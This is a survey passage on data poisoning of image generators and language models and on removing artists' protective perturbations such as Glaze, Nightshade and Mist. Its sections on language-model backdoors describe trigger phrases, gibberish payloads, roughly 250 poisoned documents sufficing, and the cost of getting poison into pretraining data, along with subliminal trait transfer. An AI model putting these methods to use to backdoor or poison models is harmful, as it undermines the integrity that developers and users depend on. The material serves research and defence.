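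Geiping and colleagues also tried the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trained models on customers' data without revealing the models' design. They perturbed 0.1% of ImageNet by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. The wrong label was among the model's five most likely answers in all five runs, but ranked first in only one.

Filters for unusual training images did little better than guessing, because the poisoned images lie among the clean ones in feature space. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that no single image has much influence, reduced the attack's success rate. But reducing it to below 15% also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

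### Nightshade

Image generators train on up to billions of pictures, and earlier poisoning attacks typically needed to control close to 20% of the training set. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) argued that the number of pictures of the targeted concept matters more than the size of the whole dataset. A generator learns what "dog" means mainly from pictures with dogs in their captions, and most concepts appear in only a small share of captions. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the concepts each accounted for less than 0.04% of the pictures.

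Nightshade comes from the University of Chicago group that made Glaze. Glaze protects one artist's style against fine-tuning, while Nightshade aims to damage a whole concept in a model that trains on scraped pictures. To make a generator draw cats when someone asks for a dog, it works as follows:

1. The program selects ordinary pictures of dogs whose captions clearly describe a dog.
2. An image generator makes typical pictures of cats to serve as targets.
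3. For each dog picture x and cat picture a, the program looks for the perturbation δ that brings the features of x + δ as close as possible to those of a, while keeping the visible change, measured by LPIPS, below a limit.
4. The owner publishes the perturbed dogs with their original captions.

This attack also uses feature collision, and each poisoned picture still looks to a person like it matches its caption. The poisoned generator draws a cat when prompted with "dog", whereas a poisoned classifier labels a picture of a fish as a dog. Typical cats make good targets because they all shift the model's concept of a dog in the same direction, so the effects of the poisoned pictures add up.

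Depending on the model, about 50 to 200 poisoned pictures were enough to corrupt a concept. Fewer than 100 were enough for SDXL, the newest version of Stable Diffusion at the time. The damage also spread to related concepts, so poisoning "dog" affected "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". This makes the attack harder to avoid by rewording a prompt. When Shan and colleagues poisoned several hundred concepts at once, the model also produced bad images for unrelated prompts.

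The sample counts come from models that the researchers trained or updated themselves. They trained one model from scratch on a million captioned pictures and continued the training of several open models, including SDXL, on about 100,000. A concept that accounts for 0.04% of the data has only 40 clean pictures in a set of 100,000, so 100 poisoned ones would outnumber them. The open models had already seen many clean pictures of dogs in their original training, and the poison overrode that training. But a company that trains a new model on billions of pictures would mix the poison with far more clean pictures of the same concept. Ben Zhao, who leads the project with Heather Zheng, has acknowledged that real damage to models trained on billions of samples would take thousands of poisoned ones, according to Best of SNO, a site for student journalism.

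### Raising the price of scraping

According to MediaNama (2024), Nightshade's makers say they want to make it more expensive to train image generators on unlicensed pictures, not to destroy the generators. They argue that companies have ignored artists' opt-out lists and can do so "with zero consequences". If scraped pictures might be poisoned, a company has to check them, discard them or risk a worse model, which makes buying a licence more attractive.

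The argument depends on how much the checking costs. If a company can find poisoned pictures automatically, as the tool LightShed was designed to do, the added cost per picture may be small. Nightshade's makers warned that AI companies will find ways around it over time, and that its changes are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Scientific American reports similar warnings from experts that neither Glaze nor Nightshade can protect artists' livelihoods in the long term.

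Some critics object that the poison can harm people who did nothing wrong. A company that licenses all its pictures should never encounter it, but a researcher or hobbyist may train on a poisoned picture that someone has copied to another site or into a public dataset, without knowing that the artist objected. The poison also affects related concepts, which adds to the harm, and someone could use the same method maliciously. Shawn Shan, the lead developer, told The Markup (2023) that there may be "some collateral damage", but that it was worth it to give artists a tool to fight back. He pointed out that people have also misused copyright protection. Small developers, who are least able to check their data, have reason to disagree with his judgement about whose losses matter more.

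The legal objection is less clear. Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some people consider Nightshade "akin to 'illegal' hacking". An artist who posts a perturbed picture doesn't break into any system, and the company chooses to copy the picture. But the main US computer-crime statute also applies to people who intentionally cause damage by transmitting data. It is debatable whether an artist transmits a picture to a company that takes it from a public website, and the stated aim of making unlicensed training more expensive could count for or against the artist.

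### How many poisoned items a large model needs

Language models provide the best evidence on how poisoning scales. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They planted a backdoor, an error that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

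The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text, but this made no visible difference to the attack. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to stop refusing requests after a trigger, the attack's success also depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

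A plausible reason is that the clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to contradict what the model learned from the poison. Nightshade lacks this advantage because every clean picture of a dog helps the model learn the concept correctly. We therefore can't use the figure of 250 to estimate how many pictures it would take to corrupt a common concept in a large image generator. We can also infer little from it about imperceptible changes, because anyone who opened one of these documents would see the gibberish. The poison could still go unnoticed, since nobody reads hundreds of billions of words before training on them.

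Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and more complex behaviour may take more examples. In another test, the trigger made a model switch to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues did not examine whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since shown that a backdoor can survive this training, and that it survives better in larger models.

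Getting 250 poisoned documents into the training data takes many more than 250 attempts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text posted in a web page's comments has a 0.13% chance of ending up in a finished training set, so placing 250 documents would mean posting on about 190,000 pages. The paper considers this feasible with automated commenting. Picture datasets can be easier to tamper with, because many of them list only web addresses, and the content at an address can change after someone has compiled the list. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost about $60. That is 40,000 pictures, hundreds of times the number Nightshade needed for one concept in its tests.

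None of this shows that poison has changed the output of a commercial image generator. The Nightshade experiments used open models that the researchers controlled. The AutoML test used a commercial service, but the researchers supplied the entire training set. In a 2026 survey of protective perturbations, Zhang and colleagues write that evidence beyond controlled benchmarks "remains scarce".

Such an effect would also be hard for outsiders to prove. A strange picture of a dog is weak evidence, because generators make strange pictures anyway. A proper test would compare the model with a second one trained on the same data without the poison. Rando and colleagues point out that a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars, and that later stages of training can overwrite the poison's effect. Outsiders also don't know what is in the training data, so they can't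 tell whether it included the poisoned pictures.

### Subliminal learning

In all these attacks, someone designs the poison to cause a particular error. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which training data passes a trait from one model to another without anyone designing the data to do so. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the lists. The student became fonder of owls too, although the lists never mentioned them.

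The lists look innocuous, like a clean-label poison, but the signal in them is a by-product of how the teacher writes. The signal also doesn't transfer the way adversarial perturbations do. Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student must start from the same base model.

A short calculation suggests why. Let the student start with weights θ₀ and the teacher have weights θ₀ + d, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about Jd, where the matrix J contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJd. Multiplying this by d shows whether the step goes in the teacher's direction:

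d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

The result can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at least not away from them. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, d is no longer a small change that carries mainly the trait, and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Cloud co-wrote, added a trigger, the name Michael. The researchers told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers also mixed the lists with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on this mixture answered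 in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

Clean data made unlearnable examples nearly harmless and left the backdoors of Souly and colleagues about as strong as before, but here it made the effect stronger. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the first 5,000 lists, the name Michael and the number task always occur together, and training tends to link German to the task. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve the task, so the student answers in English. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the best predictor of German.

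Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor even without a shared base model. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". It classified other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%. Clean data isn't always necessary, since another language model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer Michael in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. But a developer who tests a small batch of data by training a model on it alone may find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

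## Removing protective perturbations, and attempts to prevent it

A cloak has to be so faint that people overlook it, so anyone who wants to train on the picture can overwrite the cloak with changes that people will also overlook. Overwriting that removes the perturbation but keeps the visible content is called purification. Researchers first used it to defend classifiers against adversarial examples, and the same programs work on cloaked pictures.

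### Adding noise and rebuilding the picture

Most purifiers add random noise to a picture and then use a network to rebuild it. Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a clear sky all have the value 120, and a cloak changes them to 124, 117, 123 and 116. The purifier randomly moves each value up or down by about 20. The network has been trained on many photographs with smooth skies, so it sets all four pixels back to about 120, as it would have without the cloak. This removes the pattern meant to mislead the image generator.

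Adding noise alone does much less because the cloak remains underneath. The noise's random changes mostly cancel out in a network's features, so they do little to offset the cloak's changes, which all push the same way. Rebuilding the image erases the cloak by replacing fine detail with the network's prediction, which can also smooth away an artist's brushstrokes. Image-to-image generators let the user set the amount of noise with a "strength" between 0 and 1. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that higher values destroy more of the perturbation but are more likely to alter features such as a person's facial identity.

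Athalye and colleagues could design their attacks around a classifier's cleaning step because the classifier's owner had already chosen it. An artist, however, has to publish the protected image before the mimic chooses a purifier to remove the perturbation, so the artist can't know which purifier the perturbation must withstand.

### Noisy upscaling

The first purifier aimed at art cloaks was IMPRESS, which Bochuan Cao and colleagues published in 2023. It uses the image generator's own encoder E and decoder D. Starting from the cloaked picture, it looks for a nearby picture x′ that makes

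‖x′ − D(E(x′))‖

small, so that encoding and decoding x′ changes it as little as possible. Glaze's makers tested the code. According to Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, it had limited effect unless the artist was a well-known historical one whose work the generator had already learned.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, then tried simpler tools. They applied Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to works by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 cloaked pictures, either as they were or after cleaning them in one of four ways:

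- Gaussian noising only adds random noise.
- DiffPure adds noise and removes it with an image generator, in this case Stable Diffusion XL.
- Noisy upscaling adds noise and then runs an upscaler, a program that enlarges a picture and fills in the missing detail.
- IMPRESS++ is an extended version of IMPRESS that needs access to the generator's weights.

Glaze's developers had tested upscaling and reported that their cloak withstood it. But they had compressed the pictures as JPEGs first, and the upscaler magnified the compression artefacts. Hönig and colleagues instead added random noise before upscaling, because the upscaler had learned to remove such noise from its training images. Forgers could have used this method before any of the three cloaks came out.

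Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared each imitation with one from a model trained on the artist's uncloaked work. Five workers judged each pair, once for quality and once for style. If the cloak had no effect, they would choose the imitation made from cloaked pictures 50% of the time. The table averages the answers to both questions.

| Cloak | No cleaning | Gaussian noising | DiffPure | IMPRESS++ | Noisy upscaling |
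|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 16.7% | 25.9% | 28.8% | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| Glaze | 26.5% | 32.5% | 34.8% | 31.6% | 40.5% |
| Mist | 14.2% | 28.2% | 36.6% | 34.5% | 43.5% |

Noisy upscaling worked best against all three cloaks, and it requires no knowledge of how the cloaks work. Its success rate was about the same for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the objection to IMPRESS doesn't apply to noisy upscaling.

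Hönig and colleagues call their best imitations indistinguishable, on average, from imitations of uncloaked art. For noisy upscaling alone, this claim is slightly too strong, because raters still preferred the uncloaked version between 55% and 60% of the time. Choosing the best of the four methods for each picture raised the success rate to between 54% and 58%, but this figure is inflated because the raters' votes decided which method was best. Results also varied widely between artists. With Glaze and noisy upscaling, the success rate for quality was 12% for one contemporary artist and 56% for Edward Hopper.

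Glaze did worse than expected even when nobody tried to remove its perturbations. Hönig and colleagues calculated from the original Glaze study that mimicry should succeed at most 10% of the time, but in their tests it succeeded 26.5% of the time. They had used a popular fine-tuning script, whereas the Glaze team's script produced poorer imitations even from uncloaked art, possibly because it used an older version of Stable Diffusion. Some of the protection reported in the original study may therefore have come from the weaker script rather than from Glaze.

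The raters were not artists, unlike those in the Glaze study. Most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues contacted were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in protective tools. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary viewers' opinions matter too, because those viewers are potential customers.

### The Glaze team's reply

Hönig and colleagues told the tool makers about the attack before publishing it. The Glaze team confirmed in its reply that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and "some impact" on version 2.0. It compared the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and having a generator fill in the holes. Removing more of the cloak also removes more of the artist's own detail. The team said this damage is worst for faces and for textured or high-contrast art, while pictures with smooth, flat colours are the easiest to clean.

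The Glaze team first tested its own version of the attack. After Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the team added new results and acknowledged that the original code produced better pictures. It also released Glaze 2.1, with changes meant to resist noisy upscaling.

The attack still worked against the previous update, Glaze 2.0. Hönig and colleagues tried it on the work of Stas Voloshin, whose cartoon style the update was supposed to protect better, and the imitation was still almost perfect. They found the same with the second version of Mist. The Glaze team replied that version 2.1 protects better than earlier versions, though results vary a great deal between artists, and showed sample images of a detailed photograph, a heavily textured artwork and a smoother one. These few samples are much weaker evidence than the ratings by hundreds of artists that supported the first version.

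### LightShed

Noisy upscaling treats every picture the same way, whether or not it has a cloak. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network to recognise the cloak. Glaze and Nightshade are free to use, so anyone can make as many training pairs of clean and perturbed pictures as they need by running the tools on ordinary pictures.

Martin and colleagues describe how LightShed uses what it learns from these pairs. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds something from the compressed version, learns to ignore the subject of a picture and output only an estimate δ̂ of the perturbation. The program then measures the entropy of δ̂, meaning how varied its values are. An uncloaked picture should give a nearly blank estimate with low entropy. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program flags the picture and subtracts the estimate:

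cleaned picture = published picture − δ̂

In Foerster and colleagues' tests, LightShed detected 99.98% of the pictures perturbed with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, a company that scraped a million Nightshade pictures would miss about 200. Roughly that many corrupted one concept in the Nightshade experiments, but the missed pictures would probably be spread over many concepts and mixed with far more clean data.

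Detection alone can stop the poisoning, since the company can delete the flagged pictures. An artist who only wants to be left out of the training data might be content with that. Removal is worse for the artist, because the company can then train on the picture. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is based, reports that LightShed also removed the perturbations effectively. According to LightShed's website, its makers restrict the code to research and ask people to apply for it by email.

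The method depends on the perturbations having something in common. Foerster explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?* that a perturbation looks different in each picture, but "it's still the same process that is applied". In December 2025, Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade perturbations have a recurring structure and lower entropy than random noise. The changes follow the main patterns already in the picture, which helps hide them from people but not from a trained detector. Applying both tools to the same picture made the perturbation easier to detect.

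Making the perturbations more random might help them escape such a detector, but the LightShed researchers warn that it could also visibly spoil the picture. The Glaze team does not publish its code, to make attacks harder, but this gives little protection because a detector can learn from the pictures that the program produces.

LightShed did less well against Mist in a test by Pleimling and colleagues, even though they used the network that LightShed's makers had trained for Mist. They used Textual Inversion to teach a generator what a cat looks like from sets of five photos, and asked 15 people to compare the results. In more than 85% of comparisons, participants preferred cats learned from uncloaked photos to cats learned from photos cleaned with LightShed. However, cats learned from uncleaned Mist-cloaked photos did not differ significantly in quality from those learned from uncloaked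 photos. Mist may have had little effect in this test, in which case LightShed's poor result could reflect damage from the cleaning.

### Asking a general image model to clean the picture

Pleimling and colleagues also showed that a mimic no longer needs a special tool. They gave protected images to ordinary image generators with a short instruction such as "Denoise this image". This worked against six protection schemes, including cloaks and watermarks (hidden signals that help an owner trace a picture).

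In one test, researchers fine-tuned a generator on 19 Van Gogh paintings cloaked with Mist, then used CLIP to classify the style of the new pictures. The table shows how often CLIP ranked Van Gogh first, and how often it ranked him in the top three. INSIGHT is an earlier purifier that uses a photo of the cloaked picture as a guide to what people see.

| Cleaning method | Van Gogh first | Van Gogh in the first three |
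|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% |
| FLUX, a general image generator | 4.1% | 74.6% |

FLUX did better than the specialised method, but the low figures in the first column suggest the imitations were still far from perfect. The comparison also lacks a result for uncloaked paintings, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to Mist.

In the cat test, participants chose which pictures showed a cat better, and over 80% of their choices favoured pictures made from photos cleaned with OpenAI's GPT-4o over those made from uncloaked photos. This probably has more to do with GPT-4o than with the cloak. In another test, GPT-4o returned a picture with the same subject but visible differences, so it partly redraws what it receives. This doesn't matter if the mimic wants a typical cat, but it could be a drawback when the aim is to copy an artist's particular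 style.

### Resizing

Many cloaks lose much of their effect without anyone trying to remove them, as the tests of compressed and resized portraits showed. Guo and colleagues explained in October 2026 why resizing is so damaging. If a cloak contains a ripple that repeats every 8 pixels, shrinking the photo to half its width makes the ripple repeat every 4 pixels, and shrinking it to a quarter makes it repeat every 2. No pattern can repeat more often than that on a grid of pixels, so further shrinking removes the ripple.

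A cloak computed at full resolution consists mostly of fine patterns, because the usual gradient steps make it resemble random noise. The editing model that Guo and colleagues tested responded most to broad patterns, so much of the cloak had little effect even before resizing. On two-megapixel photos, such a cloak changed the edited picture by an LPIPS distance of 0.157. The change fell to 0.077 when the editor halved the photo's width and height, and to 0.044 when it divided them by three.

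The usual remedy is to compute the cloak on many randomly resized copies and maximize the average effect. Guo and colleagues found that this leaves the extreme sizes less protected. The change to the edited picture stayed between 0.473 and 0.518 for reductions up to a factor of six but dropped to 0.382 at a factor of eight. Their own method therefore concentrates on whichever size is currently least protected. In a simplified linear model, they proved that the best possible protection at the weakest size declines only with the logarithm of the range of sizes, an optimum that averaging does not reach.

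### Cloaks that anticipate purification

An artist can also run a purifier while computing the cloak, to find a perturbation that survives it. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable, a cloak against face manipulation. They used an image generator as a denoiser after every step of the search, so that the next step would account for its effect. Of 17 photos whose cloaks the denoiser had previously removed, only about three kept their protection. The search made almost no progress after four steps, apparently because the denoiser erased each improvement.

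A test on seventeen photos with one way of running the search can't show that a resistant cloak is impossible. Attacks on classifiers have often failed because they were badly designed, and the attempt to build a cloak may have failed for the same reason.

Other researchers have designed cloaks specifically to resist purification. AntiPure (2025) adds guidance based on spatial frequency, meaning how fine or broad a pattern is, to resist purifiers that use diffusion models. StyleGuard (2025) perturbs the features that carry an artist's style and is also meant to survive purification. Kang and colleagues tested StyleGuard and five other cloaks in November 2026. Hönig and colleagues' purification removed most of the protection, after which no combination of cloak and strength kept many artworks above the threshold for adequate protection.

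Guo and colleagues report that, after purification, their resizing-resistant cloak remained the strongest of those they compared. This is a relative result, and it concerns photo editing, where the cloak only has to mislead a model that has already been trained. Broad patterns still seem the most promising direction, and Pleimling and colleagues also recommend them. They point to VINE, a watermark that uses such patterns, although cropping 0.7% of the picture destroyed the watermark.

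### Is a removable cloak worth having?

The Glaze team compares its tool to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them. The team argues that artists suffer harm every day, so even temporary protection is worth the effort. If someone breaks it, the team will improve the tool and artists can cloak their pictures again. On its website, the team describes Glaze as "not a permanent solution" but a stopgap until laws and regulations catch up.

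Hönig and colleagues' own data offer some support for this view. Raters preferred the imitation made from uncleaned Mist-cloaked pictures only 14% of the time. A cloak therefore hinders mimics who don't know about it or don't bother to remove it. Everyone else has to take an extra step, but that is now as simple as running an upscaler or typing a short instruction.

The comparison with spam filters is imperfect because an updated filter protects against later messages, but cloaking a picture again does nothing against people who saved the old version or can find it in an internet archive.

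Hönig and colleagues also worry that artists who trust a cloak may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline, and end up worse off than without the tool. Cloaks also make the published pictures look slightly worse. The paper's claim applies only to artists who would have been more cautious without a cloak, though the Glaze team summarises it as saying that imperfect protection is worse than none.

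The number of such artists is an empirical question. Many artists in the Glaze survey were posting less, or expected to, and a cloak might persuade them to post more. But for those who feared that posting less would hurt their careers, publishing cloaked work may be reasonable even if they know that a determined mimic can remove the cloak. For an artist who would post everything anyway, relying on a removable cloak does little harm beyond the visible texture it adds.

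### Whether removal is legal

The lawsuits and rules that Zhang and colleagues cite concern training on pictures without permission, not the removal of cloaks. They include the cases that artist Sarah Andersen and photo agency Getty Images brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training content and respect machine-readable opt-outs from copyright holders.

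The closest existing rules prohibit circumventing copy protection. US law forbids bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A cloak fits this description poorly, because anyone can still open, view and copy the picture. European law defines protective measures more broadly, including transformations of the work as well as encryption, which gives an artist a better argument. But the measure must also achieve its purpose, and a company could argue that a cloak fails this test if a free upscaler can remove it. Another difficulty is that Glaze is designed to protect an artist's style, while copyright protects only particular works.

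Detection might still matter legally, because a company that detects cloaks and then removes them could hardly claim it didn't know the artists objected.

### Testing against an informed opponent

Makers of cloaks usually test them against some countermeasures, but often not the strongest available. Mist's makers tested it against DiffPure with an old, low-resolution model, and Hönig and colleagues got much better results with a newer one. Glaze's original tests did not include DiffPure.

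Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of testing. At the lowest, the unwanted system stays fixed. At the next, the picture goes through routine processing, such as compression and resizing, that isn't aimed at the cloak. At the highest, an opponent who knows about the cloak tries to remove it or trains a model to withstand it. They say claims of protection "most often collapse" at this last level. Yet they find that researchers have tested most protective methods mainly against opponents who stay fixed or adapt only weakly.
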